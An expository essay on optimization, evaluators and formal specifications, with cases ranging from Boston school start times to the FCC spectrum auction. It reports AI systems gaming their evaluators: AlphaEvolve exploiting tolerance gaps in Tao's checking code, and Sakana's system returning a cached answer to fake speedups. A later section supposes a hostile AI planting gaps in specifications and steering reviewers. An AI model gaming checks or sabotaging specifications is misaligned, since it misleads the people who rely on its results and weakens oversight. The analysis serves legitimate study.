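One task was to decide which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. If a job takes all of a machine's processors but only a quarter of its memory, the rest of the memory is wasted. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for choosing machines, and a simulator scored it on past workloads. Google then tested the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and then in the data centres. Google reported that the measurements agreed with the simulator and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations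 used to train Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%.

These tasks suit an evaluator because it can measure what Google wants, or something very close to it. But even in pure mathematics, an evaluator can have gaps. Later in 2025, Terence Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and Tao wrote that it was extremely good at finding exploits in their checking code. In one problem, they wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Their program treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, which made a distant corner almost equally far from all of them.

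The mathematicians responded by making the score more cautious. For example, the moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A shape might fit at every moment the program checks but cut through the wall between checks. Their evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With that rule, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa. The rule works like robust optimization, since the score can be too low but not too high.

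In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote programs for graphics processors, and said that many of them ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside users soon found that one program with a reported 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the original. The evaluator had computed the correct answer first and left it in memory, so the AI-written program could return that answer without doing all the work. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, and tightened the evaluator.

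Exploiting a flaw in the evaluator is worse than the optimizer's curse. When errors are random and normally distributed, large ones are rare, so even the best of a million worthless options looks only about 4.9 standard deviations better than it is. The error from a flawed evaluator has no such limit, and a solver that writes programs can construct an answer that uses the flaw. Testing the winner again on fresh data corrects for luck, but it wouldn't have helped Sakana, because the evaluator would have computed the new answers too and left them in the same place.

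### Did the field solve the wrong problems?

Cautious models and better evaluators improve the answer to a question that someone has already chosen. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979), one of the best-known figures in operational research argued that his colleagues were neglecting how that question is chosen. He wrote that managers face "messes", his term for changing problems that affect one another. For example, a factory that cuts costs by making each product in long runs may fill the warehouse with goods that nobody has ordered. Ackoff concluded that "Managers do not solve problems, they manage messes." He also thought that the field's idea of optimization and pursuit of objectivity were seriously flawed. In a 1972 speech, which INFORMS (2009) quotes in his obituary, he had complained of "how messes were murdered by reducing them to problems", and problems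 by reducing them to models.

Tomlinson (1980), in *Doing Something About the Future*, replied that critics like Ackoff had judged the field by its papers and books. Most of the work in Britain, he wrote, came from teams inside companies and government that were part of the management process. An in-house team can keep revising the question, whereas a traditional analyst takes a problem away and returns with a solution, by which time the manager may see the problem differently. Tomlinson was partly defending his own practice, since he came from the National Coal Board, which had such a team. Outsiders had trouble checking his claim because little of this work appeared in print.

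Others accepted part of the criticism. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* admits that practitioners know about messes and still put their models into large systems that will disturb the results. Two decades later, Pidd (2001) found in *The futures of OR* that the field had survived and, in Britain at least, had changed in some of the ways Ackoff suggested. A character in a column by INFORMS (2010) recalls that Ackoff laughed when asked how far he would trust a doctor who pronounced the same patient dead three times, at ten-year intervals.

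UPS's experience supports both sides. The first version of ORION solved a textbook problem rather than the one drivers faced, as Ackoff would have expected. An in-house team then found a better question by working with the people who planned the routes, much as Tomlinson described. The team also deliberately left part of the mess alone. The best route depends on which packages are in the van, and researchers usually treat assigning packages and choosing routes as one problem, but UPS kept its old assignment method so as not to change too much at once. Once ORION was running, planners had better estimates of how long each driver would need. They used these estimates to improve the assignments, and the savings kept growing after the first year.

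## Can the aims of public policy be written as an objective?

UPS could decide for itself what made a delivery route good, but a city has to plan for people who want different things. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that this makes most public policy problems unsuitable for the methods of science and engineering. They called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant rather than immoral. Their examples include where to build a motorway, how to adjust a tax rate and what to do about crime. A "tame" problem, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, has a clear aim, and people can tell whether they have solved it.

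### What makes a problem wicked

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems. The most important one for formal questions is that nobody can state such a problem completely before thinking about solutions, because each description of the problem already implies a remedy. For example, someone who blames poverty on a lack of skills will look for the problem in the schools, while someone who blames it on poor health will look in the clinics.

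Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. Planning has no equivalent of checkmate, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions are better or worse instead of true or false, and people with different interests judge them differently. Waiting for the results doesn't settle the disagreement, because the consequences go on for decades. A city also can't test a motorway by building it, because the effects can't be undone.

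Rittel and Webber write that "the wicked part of the problem" is choosing a solver's options, constraints and objective. In their view, people have already made the most important decisions by the time operations research can help. They wanted planning to be an argument in which the people involved would gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution at the same time.

Later scholars thought the division into wicked and tame was too sharp. In 2017 John Alford and Brian Head argued that problems can be more or less wicked, depending on how well people understand them and how much the people involved disagree. In 2019 Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe rejected the division altogether, partly because scientists' problems are less neatly defined than Rittel and Webber assumed.

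The theory is also hard to test, because whenever a formal method works, a supporter can reply that somebody had tamed the problem first. Rittel and Webber credit earlier professionals with paved streets, clean water and sewers, and explain these successes by saying that people agreed on the aims. It is more useful to ask who tamed the problem in a particular case, and how much was left for a solver to do.

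### Finding room for television stations

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, bought frequencies from television stations and sold them to mobile phone companies. According to *The Broadcaster-Repacking Problem* (2016), it could buy from 1,877 stations and had 62 potential buyers. Phone companies need large continuous blocks of frequencies, so the FCC had to move many of the remaining stations to other channels.

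Two nearby stations on the same channel interfere with each other, and sometimes two on neighbouring channels do too. Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, describe how they turned the search for a workable arrangement into a SAT problem. For each station s and channel c, a variable x(s, c) is true if the station uses that channel. The rules are that

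- every station has at least one of the channels it is allowed to use,
- no station has more than one, and
- x(s, c) and x(s′, c′) are never both true if those two assignments would interfere.

The data covered 2,990 American and Canadian stations and about 2.6 million forbidden combinations.

The FCC offered each station a high price for its licence and then lowered the offer in steps. A station could refuse at any point and stay on the air. Before each reduction, the software checked whether the station would still fit alongside all the stations that had refused. If not, its price stopped falling.

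Suppose two channels remain, and stations A and B, which interfere with each other, have both refused to sell. Station C interferes with both, so there is no room for it, and the FCC has to buy it at the current price. If C interfered only with B, it could share A's channel, and the FCC could offer less.

An auction needed tens of thousands of these checks, and the FCC allowed about a minute for each. In simulated auctions, the solver settled more than 95% of them in time. When it ran out of time, the auction assumed there was no room for the station. This could make the FCC pay too much but could never leave a station without a channel. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, concludes that without such advanced solvers the FCC would have needed a different kind of auction.

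The auction freed 14 television channels and raised $19.8 billion. Of this, $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters that gave up their licences, and the government kept more than $7 billion after costs.

Congress had settled the most contentious matter in a 2012 Act, which entitled a station that didn't sell to interference-free coverage of its area, but not to its old channel. If stations had been entitled to keep their channels, a single one in the middle of a block could have demanded an enormous price. The FCC had also defined harmful interference, using a standard simulation of radio signals. The solver's problem therefore didn't include the trade-off between local television and mobile internet.

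The formal rules left some opportunities for manipulation. Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues calculated in 2017 that a company with several stations could gain by keeping some out of the auction to raise the price of the others.

### Who should get a kidney?

Someone with failing kidneys may have a relative who is willing to donate one but isn't a match. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap, with each donor giving a kidney to the other pair's patient. Three pairs can do the same in a ring. Longer rings are rare because the operations usually have to happen at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own relative has received a kidney.

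The formal problem is to choose which kidney swaps to carry out, given a list of which donors match which patients. Each patient-donor pair can take part in at most one swap, and the solver maximizes the total weight of the patients who receive a kidney. If every patient has a weight of 1, this maximizes the number of transplants.

Suppose pair B can either swap with A or join a ring with C and D. With equal weights, the ring wins by 3 to 2. A committee might instead give patient A a weight of 3, perhaps because A has waited longest. The swap then wins by 4 to 3 and one fewer person gets a kidney, a result that no medical test can show to be right or wrong.

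In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm presented a method that could handle 10,000 patient-donor pairs, enough for a national kidney exchange. American hospitals now carry out more than 1,000 kidney transplants a year through exchanges.

Committees have usually chosen patients' weights in kidney exchanges ad hoc, according to Freedman, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2020) in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They asked members of the public which facts about patients were acceptable to consider, had them choose between pairs of imaginary patients, and calculated weights from the answers. In simulations, using these weights instead of giving no one priority changed who received a kidney. But the exact weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked the patients. A committee may therefore only need to agree on the order, which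 is easier than agreeing on how much more one patient should count than another.

People disagree about the ranking too. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes drawing the weights at random from the range of views people express, so that no single ranking always determines the outcome.

### Boston's school buses

In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a contest to improve Boston's school bus routes. Buses took up more than 10% of the school district's $1 billion budget. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the team's program, which assigns students to stops within walking distance, connects the stops into trips, and combines trips for different schools into a daily schedule for each bus.

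The best trips for one school may be bad for the district. A school might need only two buses if each makes a long trip, but those buses might then be too late to serve a second school. The program prepares several sets of trips for each school, then chooses among them for all schools together. In tests, choosing between two sets per school improved the results by 20% compared with using each school's own best set.

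The program needed only 530 buses, while planners working by hand had used 650. The district took just 50 buses off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The model did not include accidents or bad weather, so the team scheduled buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school started to allow for delays, although unloading might take only three minutes.

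Louisville, Kentucky, was less cautious in 2023. Its school district hired a company that used AI to cut the number of routes by 18%, from 730 to 600, and on the first day some children didn't get home until almost 10 p.m. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues that what people decide to optimize usually matters more than how they do it. Boston's program had proposed removing the same proportion of buses, but the city removed only 8% at first. Although the two districts differ in many ways, a smaller cut leaves more spare capacity to handle whatever the model omits.

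### Boston's school start times

The same MIT team then worked on when each school should start. One bus can serve three schools in a morning if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, but only one if they all start at 8:30. Moving high schools later therefore tends to push elementary schools earlier.

There were good reasons to change the old schedule. About 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m., although teenagers' body clocks make it hard for them to fall asleep early. A third of elementary students finished after 4 p.m., and many had to walk home in the dark in winter. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods also tended to start later.

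After consulting the public, the district chose four aims: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs students, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted the result to be fair. The program looked for the start times with the lowest total of

a(S, t) for every school S + b(S, t, S′, t′) for every pair of schools S and S′.

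Here a(S, t) measures how bad it is for school S to start at time t, and b measures how hard it is for two schools to share buses if they start at t and t′. Officials could change the weight of each aim, and the team explored tens of thousands of compromises.

In the plan the district chose, only 6% of high school students would have started before 8 a.m., and 15% of elementary students would have finished after 4 p.m. Estimates of the savings varied. The Dorchester Reporter (2017) noted that officials at public meetings mentioned $5 million to $10 million, including the savings from new routes. The team's preprint gave a figure of up to $18 million available for classrooms. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account, gives an additional $12 million a year.

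Boston's School Committee unanimously approved the new policy on December 6, 2017. When families saw the actual times, they protested, and the district withdrew the plan on December 22.

### Who objected, and why

The plan changed the start times of about 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 17 elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against it. Many parents objected that they would have to pay for more after-school care, which could already cost over $700 a month for two children. The savings estimates counted only the district's money, so they left out these costs. If 12,000 families had each paid an extra $1,000 a year, their combined costs would have equaled the district's expected savings.

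None of the four aims measured how much a school's time would change. The team could easily have added such a measure, since it depends on one school at a time and fits into a(S, t). If the penalty were the square of the change in hours, moving one school by two hours would add a penalty of 4, while moving two schools by one hour each would add a total of 2. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school's time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next, which a program could check.

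With the penalty added, people would still have had to decide how much disruption to accept for the sake of teenagers' sleep. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), law professor Ellen Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity, because the old times favoured some groups.

Equal start times were also an imperfect proxy for fairness, because the same timetable could affect families very differently depending on their jobs. Under the plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., compared with 39% of white students under the old schedule. The MIT team noticed that most critics came from wealthier areas, which had the most to lose. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, also opposed the plan. It argued that parents of colour were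 more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, so a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55 p.m. would be harder for them to manage.

Joichi Ito of MIT, whom Goodman quotes, believed people would have supported the plan if they had understood its aims. Some might have, but the NAACP objected to the plan's effects, which a better explanation of its aims wouldn't have changed. A district survey had already found broad disagreement about the best start time, even among families at the same school.

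### A second attempt in San Francisco

The researchers' view of their own role changed after Boston. In their 2019 preprint, they hoped that officials could follow an objective standard agreed by the community instead of the "political whims of special interest groups". Delarue later told UVA Darden, the business school where he now works, that a good schedule matters, but less than having people who know the district explore what is possible and what they want.

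He and Martin tried this in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma: officials know the aims but can't solve the problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the aims. The team cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds by using a rougher estimate of bus costs. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet, look at the resulting schedules and change their minds. They were looking for "good enough" schedules rather than a single best one.

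In 2021 San Francisco adopted new start times for all 133 schools, which saved about $5.5 million a year. A year later, a survey suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. Officials worked out what they wanted while looking at possible solutions, which is close to what Rittel and Webber recommended.

San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later starts for older students, so keeping the old times wasn't an option. Schools were teaching online because of the pandemic, and families had to make new arrangements for the return to classrooms anyway. The case can't show how much of the success was due to the interactive tool.

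### Taxes for simulated people

Researchers can test policies on a simulated population without provoking public protest. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes designing income taxes this way. Simulated people gather materials, trade and build houses for money, and each learns by trial and error to earn as much as possible with as little effort as possible. A separate AI system, the planner, learns which tax rates score best once people have adapted to them.

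The planner's score is total money multiplied by equality, where equality ranges from 0 when one person has everything to 1 when everyone has the same. For two people, equality is 1 minus the difference between their amounts divided by the total. The score is then the total minus the difference, which equals twice what the poorer person has.

| Richer person | Poorer person | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
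| $90 | $10 | 0.20 | 20 |
| $50 | $30 | 0.75 | 60 |
| $30 | $30 | 1.00 | 60 |

The last two rows have the same score, although in one of them the richer person has $20 more and the poorer person loses nothing. In a larger population, extra money for the richest person also adds nothing to the score. Some people would accept that and others would not, but using the formula settles the question for all of them.

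By this measure, the planner's taxes did 16% better than those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. They scored well even though the simulated people learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. If the rate is 50% on the first $100 and 10% above that, someone who earns $100 in each of two years pays $100 in total, but someone who earns $200 in one year and nothing in the other pays $60.

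A follow-up, also called *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that in very simple economies the system found the same taxes as economic theory. This is good evidence that the training works, but the system and the theory both assume that people rationally pursue their own gain. The simulated people can't emigrate, resent an unfair tax or vote the government out. Choosing the best-scoring policy from such a model also risks the optimizer's curse, in which the top score tends to be an overestimate. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), from the AI Economist team, says that its simulation leaves out many aspects of the real world and that the team does not endorse using the resulting policies.

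### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Agreed aim | Power to enforce the rules | Main effects outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum auction | Set by Congress | FCC controls the licences | Owners who hold back stations |
| Kidney exchange | More transplants, with priorities set by committees | Hospitals control the operations | Swaps that fall through |
| Boston bus routes | Fewer buses without longer rides | District controls the buses | Traffic and weather |
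| Boston start times | Broad aims, but not their relative importance | District sets the times, but protests can stop it | Childcare, jobs and family routines |
| Simulated taxes | Chosen by the researchers | Only in the simulation | Most of a real economy |

Boston is the best comparison because the same research team worked on both projects there. The new bus routes hardly changed children's travel times, but the new start times would have changed the working day of thousands of parents. Legal authority wasn't enough to carry out the start-time plan, whose largest drawbacks were outside the model.

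These cases support Rittel and Webber's view of where the difficulty lies, but not their conclusion that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is "bound to fail". Congress decided, without a solver, what broadcasters were entitled to. The formal question that remained was hard enough to require new software, and answering it helped free frequencies worth billions of dollars.

An agreed aim also doesn't help if the program can't change what causes the problem. Boston used another algorithm to assign students to schools, partly to give them fairer access to good ones. Boston Magazine's *An Algorithm “Diminished Integration” at Boston Schools, a Report Found* describes an evaluation that found journeys were shorter on average but inequality continued. Good schools were unevenly spread across the city, so no assignment could give every student one close to home.

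## Can AI write and check the specifications?

San Francisco's officials could try out school timetables because researchers had already built the model behind their spreadsheet. Most people with a problem have no researchers to do this for them. If AI could both state problems formally and solve them, many more problems could be formalized, and they might lose less of their value in the process.

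In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that AI would soon make proofs about software easy to produce, and that the challenge would then "move to correctly defining the specification". He considered this progress, because writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand. He also thought that AI could help write specifications, and that the risk of it losing some of the meaning in translation was manageable.

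Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argued in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the difficulty lies in proof. Good engineers know what they want to build, he wrote, but lack the resources to prove it correct. He also expects specification to become "the core engineering discipline", so the two men differ mainly in emphasis. De Moura has in mind software such as compression libraries and databases, where a published standard or an existing program already describes the right behaviour. For such cases, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this could be a program that tries every arrangement, and an AI would write a fast program and prove that the two always give the same result.

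Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, answered both men in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026). One AI-written specification he examined let a program import a data file if the file was signed or the policy allowed unsigned files. It then listed a property to check, that the program refuses an unsigned file when the policy forbids them, which only repeats the definition. Wayne sees the same fault in almost every specification that AI writes. An expert in distributed systems had got AI to state a more useful property, that a read never returns an older version of the data than one already saved. But if people need to know formal methods to get good specifications out of AI, AI won't help beginners much. Wayne added that his post might be "laughably obsolete by June".

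### Small programs

The first measurements supported de Moura's view. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for 51.0% of the tasks, but a valid proof for only 3.6%. Up to 64 rounds of correction with Lean's error messages raised the proof rate to 22.2%.

Proofs soon stopped being the main obstacle on tasks of this size. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three AI agents on CLEVER, a similar collection of 161 tasks. No system had completed more than one task in CLEVER's original evaluation. Over two runs, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 produced a defensible specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. The agents themselves judged which specifications were defensible, although Sosso and colleagues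 inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable.

CLEVER's official scores do not show most of this progress. A specification counts as correct only if someone can prove it equivalent to a human-written reference, but Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161 references. The CLEVER team accepted all 80 findings. In 15 tasks, the reference had "P and Q" where its writer meant "if P, then Q". For example, "the list has an item, and the result is its largest item" is false for an empty list, so no program could satisfy it for every list.

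The agents still struggled with ambiguous wording. In 13 tasks with a sound reference, they read the description differently from the reference's author, and both readings were defensible. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of the 105 tasks it hadn't matched in its second run. It wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched a reference. Most disagreements concerned inputs at the edge of what the task allowed. Two of the infeasible tasks depended on unproved conjectures. One was to find the nth prime Fibonacci number. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many, so nobody can prove that a program will always find the next one.

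### Tests from ordinary software

Each CLEVER task is a single short function with a description written for that task. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. It draws 7,413 property-based tests, which check a general rule on many random inputs, from 497 public Python repositories. An AI agent tried to translate each test and the code it checks into Lean, and succeeded with 2,623 of them (35%).

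Some of the remaining attempts failed because they used Lean functions that don't exist or mixed up data types. Others contained recursion that Lean couldn't confirm would end, or ran out of time. Python also lets programmers change what a function does in ways that are hard to trace, so the agent sometimes couldn't find the code it had to translate. These failures have as much to do with the two languages as with knowing what the programmer wanted.

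Even a successful translation could fail to capture what a test was checking. The agent treated clocks, networks and databases as unknowns, so a requirement to respond within 100 milliseconds has no meaningful Lean version. Another test came from a program that handles public alerts. The real program stores each alert under a reference, replaces an alert if another arrives with the same reference, and deletes alerts on request. The Lean version adds every alert to the end of a list, and its theorem is that adding a list of alerts gives back that list. The theorem is true, but the programmer was testing a different property. The agent hadn't seen the code that stores alerts or the rule that the test's references never repeat.

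In a sample of the translated problems, three AI models proved an average of 70% of those rated easy and 49% of those rated hard. Both rates are above the 35% success rate for translation, so translation was the harder step here, unlike on Verina. The comparison is rough, because different models did the translating and many of the theorems are about placeholders for missing code. Still, the result fits Kleppmann's prediction.

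### Textbook mathematics

AI has become very good at translating ordinary language into formal statements (autoformalization), at least for textbook mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tested AI translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well-formed and AI judges agreed that it had the same meaning as the original. They then examined the translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected.

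| Translator | Accepted by Lean | Also accepted by the judges | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87% | 58% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% | 3 of 29 |

For comparison, *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project in which 60.7% of the well-formed statements failed a check of their meaning.

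With Lean's error messages as its only tool, GPT-5.2 produced 203 well-formed translations, up from 54, and 127 faithful ones, up from 45. The other 76 were well-formed but failed the judges' check, often because the agent had changed the meaning while revising to remove errors. In one example, the textbook statement was that a group of matrices contains the identity matrix, and the translation left out the condition that the matrices be invertible. Lean's library defines the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

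With the two newest models, most of the rejections were the judge's mistakes or came from flawed textbook statements. This is expected when errors become rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 translations are wrong and the judge misjudges one in ten of both the right and the wrong ones. It rejects 9 wrong translations and 99 right ones, so about 8% of its rejections are real errors. A judge can therefore be useful for a weak translator, but when the translator is strong, people reviewing the rejections spend most of their time on correct translations.

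The error counts for the newest models are less certain than the others. Humans reviewed the rejections of GPT-5.2 with tools, but AI reviewers checked the rest, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

### Optimization problems

Solving a company's planning problem takes data as well as a description of the problem. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to turn a written problem and separate data tables into a mathematical model that a solver could use. For the bakery, an AI might have to ignore an irrelevant column, calculate the profit on a cake from its price and costs, and forecast Saturday's demand from earlier sales.

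An AI-written optimization model scored 1 if the solver reached the same best value with it as with the reference model, and got partial credit for coming close. The best AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored at most 0.77. Some of the shortfall may be due to faulty references, as it was with CLEVER, because AI also produced the references. An optimization model can also score well despite missing a constraint, if that constraint doesn't affect the answer for that day's data.

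### Ways to check a specification

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, who developed the IronSpec framework for testing specifications, point out that nobody can prove a specification correct. A proof would need a second formal statement of what people want, and someone would have to check that statement too. People therefore look for other evidence that a specification is correct.

Testing a specification on examples takes little effort. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) takes an input with its correct output and checks whether the specification accepts that output and rejects random alternatives. One of the paper's specifications was for a program that reports whether a list is a rotated version of a sorted list, as 3, 4, 1, 2 is. It required only that any "yes" answer be correct. The right answer for 1, 2, 3 is "yes", but the specification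 also accepted "no", so a program that always answers "no" would have met it.

This method, with some help from an AI prover, revealed problems in 16 of Verina's 189 tasks and 18 of CLEVER's 161, about 10% in all. The specification was too weak in 28 of these 34 tasks. But Sosso and colleagues later found 80 faulty references in CLEVER, so the examples had missed most of them. Examples can't reveal an unwanted restriction that they all satisfy, which is how three wrong specifications passed the tests that Feng, Kurin and colleagues ran on their own system's work. Rejecting every alternative output also makes sense only if a task has a single right answer.

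Examples can reveal an ambiguity that the user hadn't noticed. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, or 1, 3, 4 if the user wants to drop every number that occurs twice. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In one study, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

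Another check is to list what should and shouldn't follow from a statement, then test the list with a proof assistant. Putting zeros into the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem would expose the mistake at once. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, automated this approach and tested it on their own collection of correct and faulty translations. It caught 89.6% of the faulty ones, compared with 63.3% for an AI judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the correct ones. The method can't detect a difference in convention if all the expected consequences hold under both conventions. Aletheia often solved Erdős problems under the wrong convention. An AI that misreads a term in the statement may also misread it in the consequences.

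Another approach is to have two systems translate the same text independently and try to prove the results equivalent. This catches mistakes that only one of them makes. It also caught grading errors in Zhang and colleagues' study, where Lean confirmed the equivalence of nine pairs of translations that the judge, GPT-5.2, had graded differently. But failing to find a proof doesn't mean that two statements differ, and two systems can make the same mistake. In CLEVER, some specifications passed because they repeated an error in the reference. Others passed because no program could satisfy either version, so the two were equivalent but useless.

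De Moura suggests that AI explain specifications in plain language for people who can't read Lean. A user who reads "drops every number that occurs twice" will notice if that isn't what they wanted. But the explanation may describe the intended specification instead of the one the AI wrote, and omissions are easy to overlook even in the formal text. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although returning an empty list always satisfies it. Among the hardest translations in Zhang and colleagues' study, any two human reviewers agreed only 70 to 75% of the time.

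### An AI that has to know about people

An AI can't tell from the words "remove duplicates" alone which result the user wants. *The Specification Spectrum* describes AI programming as a machine "guessing what the human wants", and good guesses depend on knowing who is asking and what they will do with the result. For example, an AI writing the specification for a hospital's waiting list should know that the sickest patients may not answer the phone.

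Letting an AI write the specifications removes part of the protection that closed questions offer. Unlike the AI in Arbital's dialogue, an AI that writes specifications has to know a great deal about humans, and it chooses the statements itself. A hostile AI could leave a gap in a specification, then supply a program that exploits the gap and a valid proof that the program meets the specification. People could have one AI write the specification and another, which knows nothing about the world, solve the problem. The solver would be as confined as before, but people would still have to check the specification.

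*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) replies that this check is the manageable part. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to follow, but the theorem is short, and a person can compare the formal version with the original. The same comparison is possible for software, but harder. To check what Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal rely on, people would have to read 26,000 lines. The proofs are 250 times as long, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to check when an error can occupy a single line, as the wrong constant in libcrux did.

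Reviewers do best when they can compare a specification with something, such as a published standard or a textbook theorem. They find it harder to notice what is missing. Someone reviewing a specification for the early-warning system in Greenland would have had to think of the Moon. AI could help by suggesting possible omissions, and people wouldn't need to trust it much, because they can judge each suggestion themselves and a bad one mostly wastes their time. A hostile AI could still influence them by choosing what to mention.

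Some gaps remain because people haven't decided what they want. De Moura asks who should determine what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, and notes that a public specification at least makes the choice visible. Miranda doubts that a machine can do people's wanting for them. Boston's families disagreed about school start times even after seeing the exact timetable, so no specification could have matched what all of them wanted.
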